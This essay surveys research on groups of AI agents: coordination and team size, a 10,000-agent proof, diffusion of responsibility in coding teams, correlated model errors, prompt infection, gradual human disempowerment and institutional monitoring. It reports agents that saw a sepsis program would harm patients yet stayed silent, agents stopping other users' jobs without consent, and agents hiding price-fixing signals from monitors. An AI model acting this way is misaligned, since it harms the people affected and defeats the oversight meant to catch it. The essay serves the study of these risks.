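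In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model competence, how well agents do their tasks, separately from coordination, how well they work together. In their example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. Good work needs both skills, so they measure competence with the harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to low scores. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5, even though no member's skills have improved.

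As the team grows, its members can specialise more, but they also spend more time explaining things to each other. In the example, output per member is highest when the size of the team is:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

| Average coordination score | Best size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (the coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Competence does not appear in this formula. More competent agents produce more, but putting more of them in one organisation still isn't worthwhile unless coordination exceeds 1. Above that point, each new agent makes the others more productive, and the largest organisation outcompetes the others. People can coordinate only so well because they have little time, forget things and have their own careers to consider. Copies of a single AI model might escape these limits, since they can pass on their work in full and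 pursue the same objective.

Imas and colleagues cite research in which adding agents helped about half as much as letting one agent reason for longer. They also report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, credits coordination between agents with less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs. He thinks the main cause is that single agents have become better at long tasks.

Tests of single agents could miss the moment when this changes. Imas and colleagues include a third type of worker, the coordinator, who scores only 1 for both coding and writing and would rank last in the economy on any individual test. But adding two coordinators to 12 specialists raises total output from 165 to 182, because everyone works together better. AI models could differ in the same way. If two models had equal task skills but coordination scores of 0.75 and 1.05, a test of those skills would rate them the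 same. Yet in an organisation of 10,000 copies, the formula gives the second model about 16 times as much output per copy.

Imas and colleagues call this formula somewhat "ad hoc" and present the results as consequences of their assumptions, not as forecasts. Nobody has measured where real AI systems stand on such a scale. However, the warning about tests depends on a much weaker assumption, that working in a group takes an ability that solo tests do not measure.

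The coordinator in a patchwork assigns the jobs, but agents might also settle into roles that nobody gave them. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models this with a game in which two agents each choose to go or defer. If both go, each loses 1, and if both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that can't tell whose turn it is average 2.5, so roles add 1.5 per agent.

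In the model, agents see a noisy signal of how their own record of past choices differs from their partner's. An agent that has gone more often than its partner goes again, which adds to its record. Differences between agents grow into lasting roles if the loop gain is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The loop gain combines how long records last, how clearly agents see them, how well agents interpret them and how strong the conventions are.

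Agents should become more varied before roles appear. Their variation equals the background noise divided by (1 − gain), so it is twice the noise at a gain of 0.5, ten times at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. Roles may then emerge one by one or in a sudden avalanche, and the pattern of variation indicates which to expect. The company that runs the platform could also prevent roles from forming, for example by pairing agents with similar records. Simulations support this theory, but it still needs to be tested on real AI agents. If it holds up, the monitors in Tomašev and colleagues' third layer could measure the variation among agents before a patchwork forms.

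### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent working nonstop.

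This looks like collective intelligence, but the number of agents does not tell us how much they cooperated. Suppose each agent worked alone and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one of 10,000 agents would succeed is then:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A program that checks proofs could pick out the successful attempt. Kasparov's thousands of opponents had no such program to identify their best suggestion. Many copies can therefore do what a single copy almost certainly could not, even without communicating, if a computer can check their answers. The real agents may well have divided up the problem, but Imas and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers find it hard to get agents to do this, because agents in training easily end up working separately.

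A single agent can also look like a group. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and three other researchers studied the reasoning that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out before they answer. They report that the text reads like a discussion among participants with different points of view, who ask questions, object, check and reach agreement. They call this a "society of thought". When the researchers prompted and amplified this kind of conversation, it accounted for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. In other experiments, models rewarded only for correct answers began to produce more of it.

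These experiments are good evidence that arguing back and forth helps a model reason, but not that the model contains several thinkers, since one person can also raise objections to their own plan. All the voices come from one trained network, so unlike a panel of independent experts, they may share its mistakes and any unintended goals.

Viewed more broadly, the group that solved the problem included more than the 10,000 agents. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and built the system, and generations of mathematicians developed the methods. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its approach after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the group also included two people who were competing with OpenAI.

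Whether one mind or many found the proof therefore depends on the unit of analysis. To learn why a model corrected an error, we would read that model's reasoning. To estimate how often such a run would succeed, we would study all 10,000 agents, and to decide who deserves the credit, we would look beyond OpenAI. Whichever unit we choose, we can't judge whether the system is dangerous without knowing what its parts are trying to achieve together and whether anyone can stop them.

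### Does the worry weaken or move?

The sceptics are right that a lone program would not become powerful merely by reasoning better than a person. It would also need knowledge, equipment and other agents to work with. Writers who worry about superintelligence have increasingly accepted this. Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Carlsmith's argument also covers dangerous systems made up of many smaller ones.

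But AI systems can get all of these things, and large groups of them may soon be cheap to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. If this continued, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. On the distributed view, the main worry is therefore the way large groups of AI systems are organised, rather than the intelligence of any one system.

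How dangerous such an organisation would be depends heavily on whether its members have the same goals. Evans and colleagues hope that AI systems with different purposes will keep each other in check. For example, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring program for discrimination. They call this "institutional alignment" and compare it to a court, where the roles of judge and jury matter more than who fills them. It could work well among agents with different makers and owners. But if the labour department and the company both used copies of one misaligned model, the department's AI might have the same fault it was supposed to find.

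Evans and colleagues also warn that people who fear a single superintelligence will make policies against a technology that may never exist. This warning goes too far, because 10,000 agents may all be copies of one model, and testing that model before release or preventing its theft affects every copy. They are right that these measures are not enough. After a model's release, customers can combine it with agents from other companies, and no developer can test that group before it exists.

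## How groups of people and AI agents fail

An electricity grid could fail even if every AI agent trading on it does its job. Suppose thousands of agents each buy power for their owners whenever the price drops. When it does, they all buy at once, and the sudden demand may overload the grid. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, examine herding among trading agents as one way a smart grid could fail. They point out that a system can behave badly even when its parts behave well, and that nobody can deduce such failures from the behaviour of a single part. But researchers have explained several such failures by following what passes between the agents.

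### When nobody checks the whole

People who would stop a harm if they were alone may leave it to others when they are in a group, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. To test for this in AI agents, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The team members exchanged only instructions and finished code.

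One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. The test included 28 patients with sepsis among 100, so no program could do both. Even a program that caught 27 of them without a single false alarm would cost:

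(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the teams' programs caught about 16 fewer of the 28 septic patients than the single agent's program did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

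A second task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

To find out where the teams went wrong, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams generally did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The behaviours therefore account for 84 per cent of the gap. For the news task they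 account for only 16 per cent, and even that may be chance. Diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result well but the news result poorly. Because the researchers observed these behaviours and did not control them, the 84 per cent figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

They then tried several changes to the team. The table shows how many points each added to the safety score of the ordinary team, averaged over the five models:

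| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One coder in charge of safety | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| A written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| The safety lead and the specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead could change any file. The specification did not lead agents to test more, so it probably helped by making each coder more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program did not reliably help either, as we would expect if a shared duty is easy to leave to others.

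The sepsis result shows that teams struck a different balance from single agents, not that they were less competent, since a program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score. The difference still matters because developers mostly align and test models one at a time. The study covers only Claude models.

### Requests that nobody reads in time

The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied teams of agents that each worked for a different person but had to share something limited, such as a budget or a calendar. In all four settings they tested, these teams did worse than a single agent that served everyone.

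The clearest failure came when agents arranged group meals and bookings. One user would make a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and any user's agent could place the final order. The request was delivered to the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. But it was in that agent's context, the text a model works from, in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. In the others, the agent ordered before reading its messages. The order met the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when the request was in the context, and 19 to 36 per cent of the time when it was not.

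In Hutchins's terms, the representational state reached the message queue but not the medium in which the agent made its decision. Examining only the sender or only the receiver would not reveal the failure, because the sender passed on the request and the receiver acted on the information it had.

The researchers reran failed cases with Claude Opus 5. The agents honoured the request in 46 per cent of these cases with the setup unchanged, 47 per cent when only one agent could place the order, and 73 per cent when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

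In another setting, between 4 and 16 researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 30 per cent for teams that could communicate and 7 per cent for teams that could not. Agents in large teams were often inactive. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents did something in teams of four, but only 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Adding a leader helped at every team size.

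Some agents were too active instead. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a good group result can hide bad treatment of some members.

More communication did not always help. In a clinic where agents had to find appointments for urgent patients, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81 per cent of cases when they shared only notes and a calendar, but in 70 per cent when they could also send messages. In 57 per cent of the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and the team missed the deadline, the agent handling the case had all the facts. The agent often offered a later appointment instead of moving a routine appointment. A set of instructions that included a rule against offering such alternatives raised the success rate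 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the coordinator.

The groups failed in different places, so no single remedy worked everywhere. A leader helped agents set priorities for a budget but did nothing about unread messages. The researchers designed the scenarios to create competition, so these figures do not measure how often real groups fail. Separate users, such as rival companies, may not agree to share a leader or coordinator.

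### Different models, the same mistakes

Agents can also fail together without communicating. In the example of the three analysts, a vote corrected mistakes only when the analysts made different ones. Using models from several companies often does not ensure that their mistakes will differ.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

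*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern for legal questions, where models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

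A standard formula shows how much such agreement costs. If *n* forecasters are equally good and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, together they are worth this many independent forecasters:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

| Forecasters | Correlation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents on the same model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Three models from different companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Three people | 0.2 | 2.1 |

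The correlation in the first row comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). In that study, a market of ten agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent. The other two correlations come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people.

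These figures probably overstate the danger in some respects. A tempting wrong answer may mislead people too, and as models improve, their remaining mistakes will be on the hardest questions. But shared errors are a serious problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same one.

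They also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰ of applicants, or about 0.3 per cent, would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Careful human employers might also have rejected some of these applicants as unsuitable. But if the models shared an unfair judgement, no employer could tell from its own records that every other employer had rejected the same applicant.

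### Errors that travel

Agents often use one another's output as input, so a mistake can also spread. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. In "semantic drift", agents gradually change the meaning of a message by paraphrasing it. For example, "probably safe below 40 degrees" might become "safe below 40 degrees" and then just "safe". In "prompt infection", an agent treats an instruction in another agent's output as a command and passes it on. In both cases, the failure happens when an agent accepts a message without checking it.

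The danger depends partly on who communicates with whom. Errors spread quickly in densely connected groups and less in sparse ones, but corrections also spread less in sparse groups. Bisconti and colleagues propose measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents, and what share of agents adopt a risky behaviour. They have not yet measured either, so how far errors spread in practice is still unknown.

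Copies of one model may all miss the same false claim, which would make the problem worse. Agents that pass on conclusions without the evidence may also strengthen one another's mistakes, as Hutchins's simulated networks did.

### How institutions could stop serving people

None of these failures is permanent, so none is an existential catastrophe in itself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how humanity could lose control permanently without any AI system seizing it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

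1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labour and judgement.
3. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, this dependence weakens, and people also lose much of their power to vote, protest and buy effectively.
4. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
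5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people permanently lose the ability to shape their future, which is an existential catastrophe.

States illustrate the second step. A government needs taxpayers, so it has reason to educate them and keep them productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for its security forces could depend on its citizens even less.

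Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them. But such an ideology could survive if AI systems spread it.

Solving one problem may worsen another. If people lose their wages, for example, the state could support them with taxes on AI companies. But people would then depend on the state for their income at a time when the state no longer depended on them.

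A group of people and AI agents might fail even when every AI system in it does exactly what its owner asked. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects this kind of failure to the way individuals use AI. If teams of people and AI produce work that no longer reflects the people's values but is cheaper or better than the alternatives, competition may spread that work through the economy.

Distributed cognition is a useful idea here because it draws attention to jobs people do that nobody assigned them. In a small example from Hutchins's cockpit study, pilots used the width of a speed marker to check their speed. A ministry that automates its permit office might list its clerks' official tasks and give each one to an AI system. The list would not include delaying a cruel order, leaking it to a newspaper or refusing to sign it. The AI system might do every listed task better than the clerks did, but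 the ministry would have lost one of the things that restrained it.

### Would everyone lose power?

Critics doubt that this process could disempower everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online commentary, points out that people would still own land, companies and computers after wages disappeared. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners, so power would be concentrated in a few people rather than lost by everyone. If AI were well aligned, those few could ask it for honest warnings and agree to avoid a disaster. The commentary's guess is that total disempowerment despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

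Defenders of the argument reply that legal ownership is not the same as control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends them. Defenders also think that AI in a government department would serve the department, not the person officially in charge. Critics answer that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. The example shows that someone can keep formal power after losing control, but it gives little reason to expect this to happen without a fight.

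The same commentary suggests that people could deal with the problem as it emerges, because it would develop slowly and AI could help them. This is reasonable only if they act early. A strike works while an employer needs the workers, but may achieve nothing ten years later. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking AI's share of national income and the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI.

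Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that could correct them. People organise, fight back and change their minds, and the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a smooth decline. But resistance might not restore people's influence, and a frightened government might respond by automating its police.

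*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* makes a different criticism, that the argument overstates how well institutions serve people now. The argument requires only that institutions serve people better now than they would if they didn't need people. But if the means of correcting institutions are already weak, remedies that rely on those means will be weak too.

The argument is convincing about how most people could lose power, but less so about how the most powerful people would. That is only partly reassuring, because permanent rule by a few people could also destroy most of humanity's potential.

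### What to test and how to set the rules

If groups fail in ways that single agents do not, developers and their customers have to test groups. They could give the same task to one agent and to a team, plant a fault in one part of the work, and see whether anyone finds it. They could delay a message to see whether agents act without it. Before using one model to check another, they could see whether the two make the same mistakes on the same questions. A ministry could hold a drill in which its AI system recommends something legal but plainly cruel, to see whether anyone objects and whether that person can stop it.

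Such tests take a lot of computation. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once, with a single type of team, used about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. No one can test every possible group in advance, so someone also has to supervise groups while they work.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a "governance graph", which specifies who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. The graph is meant to make following the rules the best choice for each agent, whatever goals it picked up in training. This extends the proposals for governing patchwork AGI, which also rely on rules that apply to the group.

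Institutional rules depend heavily on detection. Suppose secretly fixing prices earns an agent $100,000 and the fine is $300,000. Price-fixing is unprofitable if monitors catch more than one case in three. If agents learn to hide signals in product descriptions and monitors catch only one case in five, the expected fine falls to $60,000 and price-fixing becomes profitable again. Fines also do little to deter a system that expects to escape human control. Institutional rules are therefore most useful for agents that respond to ordinary incentives, and they cannot replace work on aligning each agent.

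### Does blaming the system let developers off?

A company whose AI agents cause a disaster might claim that "the system" failed and that nobody is to blame. Its lawyers might cite research on distributed cognition to support this claim.

But explaining a failure by how a group works does not remove responsibility from the people who set it up. In a business version of the sepsis task, somebody would have chosen the model, divided the work and decided that no agent had to test the whole program. In the group orders, the platform, unlike the users, could have held an order until an agent had read its messages. Tracing what passed between the parts helps identify who could have prevented the harm, which a court or legislature needs to know before deciding who should pay.

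The criticism is stronger when agents belonging to many different owners meet in a market that nobody designed as a whole. Giving every agent a legal owner helps if one agent caused the harm, but not if the harm came from agents interacting in a way nobody foresaw. A legislature could make the market's operator liable or require all the owners to contribute to an insurance fund. Either would be a policy decision that studying the agents' interactions would not settle.

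A company could also appoint a safety lead only to have someone to blame. The lead agent in the sepsis study had the authority to fix other agents' work, and a human lead would need similar authority to delay a launch or switch off an agent.

### Is this just accident research?

People who study accidents have long known that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small faults can combine into disasters in systems such as nuclear power stations, where the parts interact in complex ways and a problem in one quickly affects others. The engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, not just of parts breaking in sequence. A standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Although its legs and software each worked as designed, investigators concluded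 that the software had probably mistaken the jolt of the legs unfolding for the landing and shut down the engines in mid-air.

This criticism is largely right. Without a theory of cognition, accident investigators could have recommended almost everything in the studies above, including an end-to-end test, a person in charge of safety and a block on acting before reading messages. Engineers also have their own term, common-cause failure, for backups that all fail for the same reason. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves draw on research into bystanders and on a study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

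Distributed cognition does add a habit of detailed observation. Its researchers study what form information takes at each step and which unofficial practices keep the work going, even when nothing has gone wrong. This could reveal the clerk's unlisted role before an accident happens. But a good accident investigator might notice it too, so the difference is one of emphasis.

### Applying the three tests

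The idea of distributed cognition reveals failures that don't appear in a description of one AI and one user, such as the request that arrived but was never read, but it reveals few that accident research does not. It also leads to different tests and designs, though most of these follow from studying the group, whatever we call it.

The notion does worst on the third test, whether it could hide a known danger. In the sepsis study, agents sometimes saw that the program would harm patients, said nothing and finished their part. The researchers attribute this silence to diffusion of responsibility, which is reasonable because they gave no agent a hostile role. But in a real company, an agent that wanted the program to fail might leave the same record. An investigator who expects the fault to lie in the organisation might appoint a safety lead, perhaps even another copy of the agent that caused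 the harm, and close the case. So after tracing how the group failed, the investigator should also test the silent agent alone to see whether it still lets the harm happen when it can't leave the problem to anyone else.
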